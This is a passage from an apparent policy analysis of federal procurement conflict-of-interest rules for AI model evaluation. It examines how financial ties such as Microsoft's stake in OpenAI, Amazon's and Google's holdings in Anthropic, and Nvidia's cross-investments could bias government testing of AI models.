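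None of these decisions involves a minority shareholding. A shareholding looks more like a conflict than a marketing alliance does, because the owner gains whenever the lab's value rises, without having to win further business. But an officer could still find that any effect of one report on the value of a large private company is speculative.

The officer's discretion matters more here than the details of the case law. A decision to treat a 27% stake in the tested lab as a conflict would very likely survive a challenge, and a decision that it was not a significant conflict would probably survive too, if the officer had looked into the stake and recorded the reasons. Two agencies could therefore reach opposite answers and both be within the law, so a company's lawyers can't say with much confidence whether the present rules cover such a stake.

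Losing bidders have struggled to overturn these decisions. In *GAO, Courts Give Agencies More Flexibility in OCI Rulings*, Michael McGill, a partner at the law firm Hogan Lovells, predicted that *Turner* and an earlier Federal Circuit ruling would make such protests succeed less often. Pillsbury, another law firm, called a successful conflict protest "a rare outcome" in describing GAO's June 2025 DirectViz decision.

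More claims of impaired objectivity have succeeded since then. Ward & Berry counted three by January 2026: DirectViz, Castro & Company and Solutions71. These decisions don't help much with minority stakes, because the conflict in DirectViz came from the winner's own work on a related task order and the one in GAO's Solutions71 decision involved a corporate affiliate. They are more useful for showing that officers lose when they don't look into a possible conflict properly. In DirectViz, the Army had concluded that no conflict was possible, and GAO (2025) found that unreasonable.

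### What the contracting officer can find out

The FAR has no standard disclosure clause, but several agencies have adopted their own. A contracting officer can also write a disclosure requirement into a particular invitation to bid.

Such requirements usually ask bidders to report conflicts, which leaves each bidder to decide what a conflict is. In *Solers*, the agency told bidders to report any actual or potential conflict. Booz Allen did not mention VISTA, and later explained that the two had no relationship under any contract with that agency. Solers had found the tie on VISTA's website, which listed Booz Allen as a business partner. An officer who wants to know about AI investments would do better to ask bidders to list every stake in a lab and every supply or resale contract with one, whether or not they think it matters.

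Confidentiality is another obstacle. In July 2009, an AECOM executive told the Army's contracting officer that his company was negotiating with one of the bidders' subcontractors, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented him from saying which. She accepted his offer to withdraw from the review and took no further action. According to GAO, AECOM had by then known about the possible conflict for almost a year. The side agreements behind investments in AI labs, including any vetoes, could be just as hard to discover. An officer who knew they were worth asking for could insist on reading them before awarding the contract.

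GAO doesn't let agencies rely on a contractor's own assessment of whether it has a conflict, but the officer may still depend heavily on the contractor's answers. The officer in *Solers* sent questionnaires to VISTA's advisers and to executives at both companies, asked VISTA follow-up questions and consulted the agency's lawyers. VISTA's chief executive replied that the company would gain nothing from Booz Allen's win. Solers argued that the officer should not have taken such statements at face value, but GAO found the investigation reasonable.

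Inside Government Contracts' *A Tale of Two Impaired Objectivity Investigations* (2025) describes the officer's decision as "highly discretionary". PubKGroup's *OCI Waiver Effective to Cover OCIs Regardless of Merits of Protests* reports that even if the officer finds a conflict, a valid waiver defeats a protest, whether or not the complaint was right.

Most of the facts in these cases came out because a losing bidder had a reason to look for them. AI testing may lack such a bidder. Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest in the contract can protest to GAO. If an agency hired a hyperscaler to test a lab's model, the lab normally could not protest the choice of evaluator, because it would not be competing for the evaluation work. It could protest only if the evaluation was part of a purchase in which it was bidding.

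### Testing that procurement law does not cover

The government can also work with companies outside ordinary procurement. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a federal laboratory and an outside partner share staff, equipment or results. The laboratory can receive money from the partner but can't provide any. By law, these agreements are not procurement contracts. The law requires agencies to review their ethics standards for their own employees, but not to analyse the partner's investments.

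Congress has authorized some agencies to use "other transactions," agreements that pay for research or prototypes and are exempt from most procurement rules. The Defense Department used one in June 2025 for a $200 million agreement with OpenAI. The FAR's conflict rules don't automatically apply to these agreements, though an agency can write similar terms into them. GAO generally hears protests about them only over whether the agency was entitled to use one.

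CAISI's known agreements with the labs are for voluntary testing, which also falls outside procurement law. The 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were memoranda of understanding. It isn't clear whether the May 2026 agreements with the other developers have the same legal form. There is no public sign that CAISI uses other transactions for testing.

CAISI's predecessor, the AI Safety Institute, also used cooperative research agreements. It set up a consortium of companies, universities and other groups to work on AI measurement and safety, and NIST required most members to sign such an agreement. Under a similar agreement, a hyperscaler could lend CAISI engineers and computing and help test models from a lab in which it owns shares. No contracting officer would have to analyse the conflict unless the agreement required it.

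## What do Microsoft and OpenAI own, owe and promise each other?

Microsoft is both a large shareholder in OpenAI and one of its main suppliers. In June 2026 it owned about 25% of OpenAI, held a licence to its models until 2032, and had taken in $24.1 billion from it over the previous year. If a federal agency hired Microsoft to evaluate an OpenAI model, the contracting officer would have to decide whether any of these ties meant that Microsoft shared OpenAI's interests.

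### From the first investment to the 2026 amendment

The partnership began in 2019, when Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI, according to *Expert panel will determine AGI arrival in new Microsoft-OpenAI agreement* (Edwards, 2025). Microsoft also supplied billions of dollars' worth of computing through Azure, its cloud. Fortune (2025) put Microsoft's total investment since 2019 at more than $13 billion. The figures in Microsoft's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to US investors, are slightly lower. Microsoft had committed $13.0 billion and paid $11.9 billion of that by 30 June 2026.

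In November 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft had no vote on the decision and learned of it only shortly before the public did. It then offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and within days he was back at OpenAI. The episode is good evidence that Microsoft had a lot of influence over OpenAI but did not control it. Microsoft later took an observer seat on the board, which let it attend meetings but not vote. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while competition authorities were looking into the partnership.

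In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its for-profit business as OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit). Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation kept control of it. Microsoft's stake after the restructuring was roughly 27%, worth about $135 billion, according to the terms OpenAI (2025) published. That is more than 11 times what Microsoft had paid in. Without OpenAI's recent fundraising, the stake would have been 32.5%.

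In the same deal, OpenAI promised to buy an additional $250 billion of Azure services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had given it the first chance to supply OpenAI's new computing capacity.

The October deal also changed how OpenAI could establish that it had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it had defined as an AI system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as a human. Several of Microsoft's rights were due to end when OpenAI built AGI, and before the deal OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Under the new terms, a panel of independent experts would have to verify OpenAI's claim.

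This gave Microsoft some reason to prefer modest assessments of OpenAI's models, even though it owned a quarter of the company. If the panel verified a claim of AGI, Microsoft would lose its share of OpenAI's revenue and its exclusive rights. A government report that rated a model as extremely capable would not have bound the panel, but OpenAI could have cited it as evidence.

The two companies removed most of that incentive on 27 April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. Its payments to Microsoft now run through 2030 whether or not anyone achieves AGI. The main terms before and after the amendment are:

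| Term | October 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's stake | About 27% | About 25% at 30 June |
| Licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Where OpenAI can sell | API products (models that customers build into their own software) on Azure only, except to US national security customers; other products on any cloud | Any cloud, though new products normally reach Azure first |
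| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, at the same percentage, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI | A share of its sales of OpenAI products | None |
| OpenAI's Azure purchases | An additional $250 billion | No announced change |

OpenAI did not say in April what would happen to the panel. The panel may still matter for the part of Microsoft's licence that covers OpenAI's confidential research methods and models meant only for internal use. Under the October terms, Microsoft keeps those rights until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first.

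### What Microsoft would lose from a bad report

Suppose a government evaluation finds that OpenAI's newest model is unsafe, and federal agencies put off buying it.

If OpenAI loses value, Microsoft loses as a shareholder, along with the foundation, OpenAI's employees and its other investors, but little of that loss would appear in Microsoft's accounts. Microsoft uses the equity method, the usual accounting for an investor that has significant influence over a company but does not control it. It records a gain or loss according to what it would receive if OpenAI paid out its net assets at book value, which can be far below what investors would pay for the shares. In June 2026, Microsoft carried all its equity-method investments at a combined $12.0 billion, less than a tenth of what the OpenAI stake alone had been worth the previous October. A contracting officer who relied on the balance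 sheet would badly underestimate Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI.

The revenue share gives Microsoft a more direct interest in each sale. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). If agencies cancelled plans to spend $50 million a year with OpenAI, Microsoft would lose $10 million a year. But the payments are subject to a cap. If OpenAI is going to reach the cap before 2030 anyway, a lost sale only delays Microsoft's money, and once OpenAI has reached it, further sales add nothing to these payments. The companies did not disclose the amount of the cap when they announced it.

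Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models to federal agencies through Azure Government, a separate version of its cloud for public bodies. It has even more to lose on these sales. Microsoft used to pass some of the revenue from reselling OpenAI products to OpenAI, but the April amendment ended those payments, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026). If an agency cancelled a $50 million order through Azure, Microsoft would lose the whole $50 million, less the cost of running the model, while OpenAI would lose much less.

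These two interests are much more direct than KPMG's interest in the Oracle purchase. KPMG's revenue-splitting formula did not cover that purchase, but Microsoft and OpenAI have announced no exception for sales to government. If Microsoft were bidding to supply an OpenAI model through Azure, the officer would hardly need to ask about affiliates, because Microsoft would be evaluating its own offer. Section 9.505-3 of the FAR forbids that without proper safeguards.

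OpenAI can now sell to any agency through other clouds, or directly, as it did with its $200 million Defense Department agreement. Microsoft therefore matters less as a reseller than it did, but it still has an interest in those sales through its share of OpenAI's revenue.

The promise to buy $250 billion of Azure services is harder to assess. One bad report would not release OpenAI from a contract, but the contract's value depends on OpenAI's ability to pay. OpenAI already owed Microsoft $6.0 billion at the end of June 2026, so, as in *Greenleaf*, the contractor would be judging a company that owed it money. In late October, 24matins' *OpenAI rapporte 10 milliards de dollars à Microsoft en seulement trois mois* (2026) still described the $250 billion as planned purchases, so OpenAI may not have paid most of it yet.

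Microsoft could reply that computing is scarce and that it would sell other customers whatever OpenAI left unused. That is fairly convincing while the shortage lasts. But as of June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases, mainly for data centres, that had not yet begun. It warned investors that customers might use less computing than it expected. If a government report damaged confidence in AI models generally, Microsoft could have trouble finding other customers for that capacity.

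Under its technology licence, Microsoft builds OpenAI's models into its own software, including its Copilot assistants, so a dangerous flaw in a model could be a flaw in Copilot too. Microsoft might then have to fix or withdraw features that it sells to the agencies that want the model evaluated. The licence also covers the models' architecture and weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), so Microsoft would know more about an OpenAI model than almost any other outside evaluator, and an agency might well want to hire it for that reason.

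These payments are a large and growing part of Microsoft's business. The $24.1 billion from OpenAI in the year to June 2026 was about 7% of Microsoft's revenue. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Microsoft's revenue from OpenAI in the following quarter was $10 billion, or about 11% of its total. That was more than Microsoft made from either Xbox or search and advertising.

OpenAI also depends on Microsoft. In a document for prospective investors, OpenAI listed the relationship as a risk and said Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute" (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*).

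### Where the two companies compete

Microsoft also competes with OpenAI, so it may not always want OpenAI to do well. Microsoft named OpenAI as a competitor in its 2024 annual report. In its 2026 report, Microsoft told investors that many partners in its AI strategy compete with it on some products, and that its AI products compete with those of frontier model providers. Both companies sell AI assistants for office work, and an agency that has bought Copilot for its staff may see little need for ChatGPT.

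The October 2025 deal made the rivalry more open by letting Microsoft pursue AGI alone or with other companies. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone declared AGI, the deal capped the computing power it could use for the resulting models, though the cap was far above what developers were using at the time. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic, and Amazon has invested in OpenAI, so neither Microsoft nor OpenAI relies only on the other.

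How these interests balance depends partly on what the evaluator tests. A report of a fault in an OpenAI model that Copilot also uses would hurt both companies. If the report instead found that ChatGPT stored government data carelessly, agencies might move to Copilot, and Microsoft could gain more from those sales than it lost on its OpenAI shares. A conflict-of-interest rule that treated OpenAI's interests as Microsoft's would be wrong in the second case.

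### Is OpenAI an affiliate of Microsoft?

Under the FAR, the two are affiliates if Microsoft controls OpenAI or could control it. The best argument for affiliation is that Microsoft's stake in OpenAI is almost the same as the foundation's, which OpenAI put at about 26% in October 2025. An officer who borrowed the Small Business Administration (SBA) rule on roughly equal minority holdings might start by presuming that Microsoft controls OpenAI.

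Microsoft could probably rebut the SBA's presumption of control. The presumption concerns voting shares, and the companies have not published how many votes Microsoft has. Microsoft's 27% ownership share was calculated on an "as-converted" basis, which counts securities that could turn into ordinary shares as if they already had. More importantly, the restructuring gave the foundation the power to appoint and remove OpenAI Group's directors. If Microsoft can't replace any of them, it is hard to see how it has control in the ordinary sense.

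Microsoft could still have negative control over OpenAI if it can block OpenAI's decisions. When OpenAI announced the restructuring, it said Microsoft supported the change, which suggests OpenAI had needed Microsoft's agreement. A veto over a decision that big would probably fall within the SBA's exceptions, but a veto over OpenAI's annual budget would not. The companies have not published a list of decisions that need Microsoft's consent, so an officer would have to ask for the agreements.

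The contract terms are weaker evidence that Microsoft controls OpenAI than they used to be. Before October 2025, OpenAI had to offer Microsoft its new computing business first, and until April 2026 it could sell API products only through Azure, except to national security customers. Both terms restricted how OpenAI ran its ordinary business. The only restriction left from them is that new products normally reach Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support a product and chooses not to.

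Microsoft's accounts also suggest that it does not control OpenAI. If it did, accounting rules would normally require it to include all of OpenAI's revenue and losses in its own results, which it does not do. In its 2026 report, Microsoft warned investors that it has limited ability to control or influence the companies it makes such arrangements with. Microsoft has an interest in taking this position, since including all of OpenAI's losses would make its results look worse, but its auditor approved the accounts.

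The SBA's test for economic dependence would not make Microsoft an affiliate of OpenAI, because even in the latest quarter OpenAI supplied only about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, far below the 70% threshold. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an analysis that traced about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue to OpenAI. If the AI business were a separate company, the SBA might presume that it was OpenAI's affiliate, but the test counts all of Microsoft's revenue, including sales of Windows and Office.

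OpenAI is therefore probably not Microsoft's affiliate, though an undisclosed veto or block of votes could make it one. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to Fortune's *‘We expect it to leak so we’re just announcing it’* (2026). A public prospectus would have to disclose OpenAI's largest shareholders and their voting rights, which should settle most of the doubt.

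The test does not take money into account. The case for calling OpenAI an affiliate became weaker between October 2025 and April 2026, as Microsoft gave up the terms that looked most like control. Over roughly the same period, Microsoft's financial interest in OpenAI's success became much larger, as its income from OpenAI grew towards the present rate of $40 billion a year.

Accounting rules, by contrast, classify OpenAI as a "related party" because Microsoft uses the equity method for its stake. Microsoft therefore has to disclose how much revenue it gets from OpenAI and how much OpenAI owes it. A contracting officer can read both figures in the annual report, but the FAR's definition of affiliates includes no instructions for using them.

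## What ties Amazon and Google to Anthropic?

Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, slightly more than Microsoft owns of OpenAI, but neither has a vote. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its prospectus and contracts therefore reveal more about these ties than Microsoft and OpenAI have published about theirs. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $231 billion on computing from the two companies. Both resell Claude while also selling their own rival models.

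### How the stakes grew

Amazon first lent Anthropic $8 billion, in a series of deals that started in 2023, through convertible notes, which are loans that the lender can exchange for shares. In April 2026 it invested another $5 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more over time. That deal valued Anthropic at $350 billion, although other investors had offered to invest at valuations above $800 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic may have accepted the lower price because it secured computing from Amazon in the same agreement.

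Amazon bought $10 billion of Anthropic's non-voting preferred stock in the second quarter, according to Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock*. That brought its total investment to $18 billion. Amazon can provide another $15 billion under a credit facility that expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

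Google first invested $300 million in Anthropic in April 2023 and had invested $13.3 billion by July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported. According to court documents made public in 2025, Google owned about 14% of Anthropic, and its contract capped the stake at 15%. In April 2026, Google committed up to $40 billion more, with $10 billion immediately and the rest dependent on milestones, according to Fortune (2026). At Anthropic's listing, Google bought another $10 billion of shares at the public price, alongside six other suppliers, including Nvidia and Microsoft.

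The table shows the two investors' resulting positions. The figures come from Anthropic's prospectus, as reported in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) and in *Adding it Up*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026).

| | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic after the listing | 14.6% | 13.4% |
| Value at the $83 listing price | About $161 billion | About $147 billion |
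| Notes not yet converted, at the same price | About $128 billion | None |
| Money invested | About $18 billion | About $33 billion |
| Votes | None | None |
| Contractual cap on ownership | 12% | 14.99% |
| Anthropic's minimum spending on computing | $110 billion by April 2036 | $121.3 billion by July 2033 |

Amazon's 14.6% is above its 12% cap, presumably because the contract counts Anthropic's shares differently from the prospectus.

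### Convertible notes and non-voting shares

Suppose a lab's founders own all 900 of its shares. An investor lends the lab $200 on a note that converts into non-voting shares at $2 each. The investor can exchange the note for 100 shares, or 10% of the new total, while the founders keep all the votes. If the lab struggles, the investor can keep the note and ask for its $200 back. If the shares reach $80, the investor's 100 shares are worth $8,000, or 40 times what it lent.

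Amazon's notes have worked in much the same way. They convert at about $2.09 or $5.05 a share, depending on the year Amazon bought them, according to Technopolis News' *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (2026). Some became preferred stock in a funding round earlier in 2026. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (2026) that the notes left at the listing, which had a face value of $6.2 billion, converted into 1.84 billion shares worth about $152.8 billion at the listing price.

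Because of the cap, Amazon converted only about a sixth of these notes at the listing. The rest can convert at the end of each quarter if there is room under the cap, and Anthropic will repay any left at maturity in cash. The notes now convert at about $3.37 a share. If the market price fell below that, Amazon could convert at the lower price and receive more shares, which gives it some protection that ordinary shareholders lack.

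Amazon and Google both hold Class N shares, which have the same rights as Anthropic's ordinary Class A shares except over voting and conversion. Class N shares generally become voting shares when either company sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The buyer therefore has little reason to pay less for them, so Amazon and Google lose little money by giving up voting power.

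If a favorable government report raised Anthropic's share price by 1%, or 83 cents, Amazon's Anthropic shares and notes would gain about $2.9 billion in value, and Google's Anthropic shares would gain about $1.5 billion. By comparison, the subcontract that worried GAO in *Aetna* was worth $183 million.

These gains appear in Amazon's accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, most of it from Anthropic, according to its *Net sales increased 20% year-over-year*. This total was more than three times the operating income of its cloud business. Microsoft's accounting, by contrast, leaves most of the value of its OpenAI stake off its balance sheet.

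Google's parent, Alphabet, is less open about its stake. It reported large gains on "a private company" in its 2026 filings without naming Anthropic, Cape Fear Advisors found. A contracting officer would have to learn about the stake from the press or from Anthropic.

### Buying computing from the investors

In November 2024, Anthropic made Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, its main partner for cloud services and model training. By April 2026, Anthropic was using more than a million Trainium2 chips, which Amazon designs, to train and run Claude. According to Anthropic, an April deal gives it up to five gigawatts of new capacity over ten years, on chips up to Trainium4, with an option to buy later generations.

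Google supplies its own chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs). Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million of them. It has since committed to buy at least five gigawatts of Google Cloud capacity, which Fortune compared to the output of five nuclear reactors.

Anthropic owes Amazon and Google the minimum amounts whether or not it uses the computing power. If it spreads the spending evenly, it will pay Amazon about $11 billion a year and Google about $16.5 billion. It would take Amazon about 20 months to receive as much as it has invested, and Google two years. Over the full contracts, Amazon would receive about six times its investment and Google nearly four times. Most of that would not be profit, because the chips and electricity are expensive.

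Amazon's remaining money becomes available as it delivers computing capacity to Anthropic, and Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). This partly fits the common description of such deals as money going round in a circle, but Anthropic had not yet spent most of its investors' money. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion.

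Anthropic's future bills are also far larger than its savings. By early November it had committed to buy $895.4 billion of computing, about a quarter of it from Amazon and Google, while its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Anthropic will have to pay most of these bills from sales of Claude or from new investment, and a damaging government report could reduce both. Amazon and Google therefore have an interest like the one in *Greenleaf*, where the contractor's owner needed the company his firm supervised to stay able to pay him.

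It isn't clear whether Amazon or Google provided any of its investment as cloud credits. Both companies invested through notes and shares, and large parts of the contracts are blacked out. A separate $42 billion financing from the chip company Broadcom is close to payment in credits, because Anthropic can use it only to pay rent on Broadcom's equipment and can't draw it in cash.

For Amazon, the investment matters much more than the supply contract, so an officer who looked only at its sales to Anthropic would miss most of its financial interest. Anthropic's minimum payments come to about 1.5% of Amazon's yearly revenue and 4.1% of Alphabet's, according to Cape Fear Advisors, while OpenAI recently supplied about 11% of Microsoft's revenue. At the end of September, Amazon valued its Anthropic notes and shares at $238.7 billion, more than twice what Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon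 over a decade.

### Selling Claude to government

Many customers buy Claude through a cloud account they already have, and the cloud company keeps a fee. In 2023, 11% of Anthropic's revenue came through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The share was about 44% from January to September 2026, Lichtenberg reported.

This arrangement suits federal agencies, which need software that has passed government security reviews and often already have a contract with a cloud company. Amazon offers Claude on AWS GovCloud, a separate part of its cloud for government work, according to InterCapital. Google has also offered Claude to agencies through its cloud since 2025.

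The two companies' earnings from these government sales aren't public, but Anthropic's overall fees to cloud companies allow a rough estimate. Sales through cloud companies made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). That is about $7.8 billion. Anthropic's fees to the cloud companies rose by $2.7 billion in the same period. If all the fees were for these sales, the cloud companies kept at least a third of the price. On a $50 million agency order, that would be about $17 million, though the rate for government customers may differ.

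Federal decisions can put this income at risk. The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in 2026, and a federal court ruled in August that this was unlawful retaliation, according to AllMind. If such a designation stopped agencies from using Claude, the companies that resell it would lose their fees too.

If an agency hired Amazon to evaluate Claude and planned to buy the model through AWS, Amazon would be evaluating its own offer. The same would be true of Microsoft if it evaluated a model that the agency planned to buy through Azure.

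### Competing with Anthropic

Anthropic told investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors", and that the resulting conflicts of interest are "difficult to fully anticipate or mitigate". This is useful evidence for a contracting officer, because section 9.505-3 of the FAR requires safeguards when a contractor evaluates a competitor's offer. It would also weaken any argument Amazon might make that its own Nova models are too minor to make it a competitor.

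Google's position is the most awkward because it owns 13.4% of Anthropic and all of Gemini, one of Claude's main rivals. It would normally want an agency to choose Gemini over Claude because it would earn more. On a $100 million contract, Google would get the full amount if the agency picked Gemini, but perhaps $35 million, on the rough estimate above, if the agency bought Claude through Google's cloud. If the agency bought Claude from anyone else, Google would gain only through its shares.

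A safety test could give Google the opposite incentive. If a report that Claude was dangerous lowered Anthropic's share price by 5%, Google would lose about $7.4 billion on paper, far more than it could expect to make from one chatbot contract. Google might still gain overall if enough of Claude's customers switched to Gemini.

Investors sometimes criticise labs they partly own. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised concerns about an Anthropic model before a federal crackdown, according to The Information's *Amazon’s Jassy Raised Concerns About Anthropic Model Before Trump Crackdown*. Amazon's stake in OpenAI also makes it less reliant on Anthropic.

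Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies can also see its prices and terms on their platforms, and might use what they learn about its operations to improve competing products. They would learn more by testing an unreleased Claude model for the government, so the officer would also have to deal with unequal access to information.

### Is Anthropic an affiliate of Amazon?

Amazon almost certainly does not control Anthropic, because the co-founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust clearly control it between them. A company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, can elect and remove a majority of the board. Mowshowitz argues that the founders will largely run the company, since they and the employees together can overrule the trust.

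The notes don't change this. Counting them as already converted, as the Small Business Administration (SBA) does, would raise Amazon's stake to 23.6%. But they convert into Class N shares, so Amazon would still have no votes. If Amazon sold those shares, the new owners could vote, but the founders would still have their 50.1%.

Amazon could have negative control if a contract let it block Anthropic's ordinary business decisions. The blacked-out passages could contain such a veto, but that's unlikely, because securities rules let a company withhold only terms that it considers immaterial, and Anthropic would have trouble calling a veto over its budget immaterial. The terms it withheld include chip prices and the targets that release more funding. Delaware law gives owners of non-voting shares a say over some changes that would harm their class of shares, but the SBA doesn't count vetoes that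 only protect an investment as negative control.

The SBA's test for economic dependence doesn't establish a tie either. Anthropic supplies a tiny part of Amazon's revenue. Even if the SBA treated the three cloud companies as the customers for all the Claude they resell, together they would account for about 44% of Anthropic's revenue, well below the 70% threshold.

The best argument for affiliation is that Amazon is Anthropic's shareholder, lender, chip supplier and reseller, and the SBA can consider all of a company's ties together. Anthropic would find it very hard to replace Amazon, so Amazon's views must carry some weight. But it is difficult to call this influence control when the founders have a majority of the votes.

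### Is Anthropic an affiliate of Google?

The case is even weaker for Google. It has no notes left to convert, its contract limits it to owning 14.99% of Anthropic, and the court documents showed that it had no board seats. Its stake is about the same size as Amazon's, but the SBA's presumption about roughly equal holdings applies only to voting shares, and Google has none.

Google can withhold money if Anthropic misses its revenue targets, which gives Anthropic a reason to pursue sales. This power doesn't let Google choose Anthropic's managers or decide how they run the company. Anthropic also had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it could have operated for some time without Google's next payment.

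Google does have an affiliate in this market, because Alphabet owns both Google and the rest of the group that develops Gemini. If Google evaluated Claude, an officer who relied on the affiliate test would count Google's interest in Gemini but not its $147 billion stake in Anthropic. The officer would see why Google might be too harsh on Claude and miss why it might be too lenient.

Anthropic's own disclosures have a similar gap. The prospectus sections on principal shareholders and related parties cover people and companies with voting shares, so Amazon and Google don't appear there, as Cape Fear Advisors pointed out. An officer would have to look for them in the prospectus's passages on financing, computing and risk.

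## How do chip suppliers and cross-investments connect rival labs?

Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon have each invested in two rival labs, OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia also supplies chips to nearly every frontier lab, directly or through cloud companies. An agency that wanted a large technology company to evaluate one lab's model would have trouble finding a company with no money at stake in that lab or its main rival.

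### Nvidia and OpenAI

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI signed a letter of intent for Nvidia to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI in stages as OpenAI installed Nvidia's systems. That November, Nvidia described the plan as a partnership to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of those systems.

Nvidia's plan to invest $100 billion in OpenAI became a $30 billion stake, according to Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026). At the end of January 2026, Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told reporters in Taipei that Nvidia would join OpenAI's funding round with what might be its largest investment ever, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia CEO Says New OpenAI Investment May Be Largest Yet* (2026).

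Nvidia then agreed to support OpenAI in another way. In August, it agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments on data centres in Pike County, Ohio, according to its report for the quarter ending in July (Nvidia, 2026). The developer SB Energy is building the site in nine phases, and an OpenAI affiliate will lease each phase for 20 years. If the affiliate defaults, Nvidia must cover defined parts of its rent and power bills. In return, the site will host only Nvidia's AI hardware, with limited exceptions.

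If the guarantees reach their cap, Nvidia will have $135 billion at stake in OpenAI, including its shares, more than the amount in the original letter. But Nvidia pays nothing under the guarantees unless OpenAI's affiliate defaults. They take effect only as the leases begin, with the first phase due in the year ending January 2029. They shrink as OpenAI pays its rent and end early if OpenAI earns a satisfactory credit rating.

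Once they take effect, the guarantees will give Nvidia a more direct interest in OpenAI's finances than the one in *Greenleaf*, because Nvidia would have to pay OpenAI's bills itself. But a guarantee carries no voting rights, so it is weak evidence of control.

Nvidia's earnings from OpenAI are hard to determine because OpenAI gets much of its computing from cloud companies that buy Nvidia's chips. In its quarterly report, Nvidia estimated that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue this way. Nvidia did not name the company, but OpenAI describes itself in the same words.

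### Nvidia's other investments

In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and it invested part of that in a February 2026 funding round that valued Anthropic at $380 billion, according to AllMind. At that valuation, the full $10 billion would have bought about 2.6% of the company. As part of the November deal, Anthropic agreed to run its models on Nvidia's systems for the first time.

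By September 2026, Nvidia was in talks with Anthropic about becoming an anchor investor in its listing, according to Insider Monkey's *Nvidia's Anthropic Investment*. Nvidia was one of the suppliers that bought shares in a private sale alongside the listing, which Anthropic completed on 20 November (Anthropic, 2026). Nvidia may have no votes, since Anthropic's non-voting Class N shares belong mainly to what its prospectus calls "strategic business partners".

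Nvidia also owns part of xAI, which announced in December 2024 that both Nvidia and AMD had invested. Nvidia's *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral and three younger labs among the model builders driving demand for computing.

By July 2026, Nvidia held shares worth $99 billion in total and had promised to invest another $25 billion. *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that the company spent that amount on other companies' shares in the nine months to 25 October, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, called Nvidia "double exposed" because a slump in AI spending would hurt both its chip sales and its investments.

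Sales still matter far more to Nvidia than any one stake. Its revenue was $115.8 billion in its latest quarter, so its $30 billion investment in OpenAI equals less than a month of sales.

Nvidia also has agreements with cloud companies that buy its chips and rent them out, in which it promises to rent computing that they can't sell to anyone else. If a cloud company finds other customers, Nvidia's obligation falls, and Nvidia may receive a share of what those customers pay. A lab that rents from one of these companies could therefore bring Nvidia income without having a contract with it. Nvidia's commitments under these agreements came to $32 billion in October. Nvidia also owns shares in some cloud companies, including CoreWeave, whose large customers include OpenAI.

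Nvidia supplies chips to AI labs and also develops its own open models, including the Nemotron family. If an agency hired it to score competing bids that included a lab's model, a contracting officer could reasonably treat Nvidia as a competitor under section 9.505-3 of the FAR and require safeguards.

### OpenAI's claim on AMD shares

OpenAI gained a financial interest in a supplier in October 2025, when it agreed to buy chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips. As part of the deal, AMD gave OpenAI a warrant, which is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. The warrant covers up to 160 million shares at one cent each, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025).

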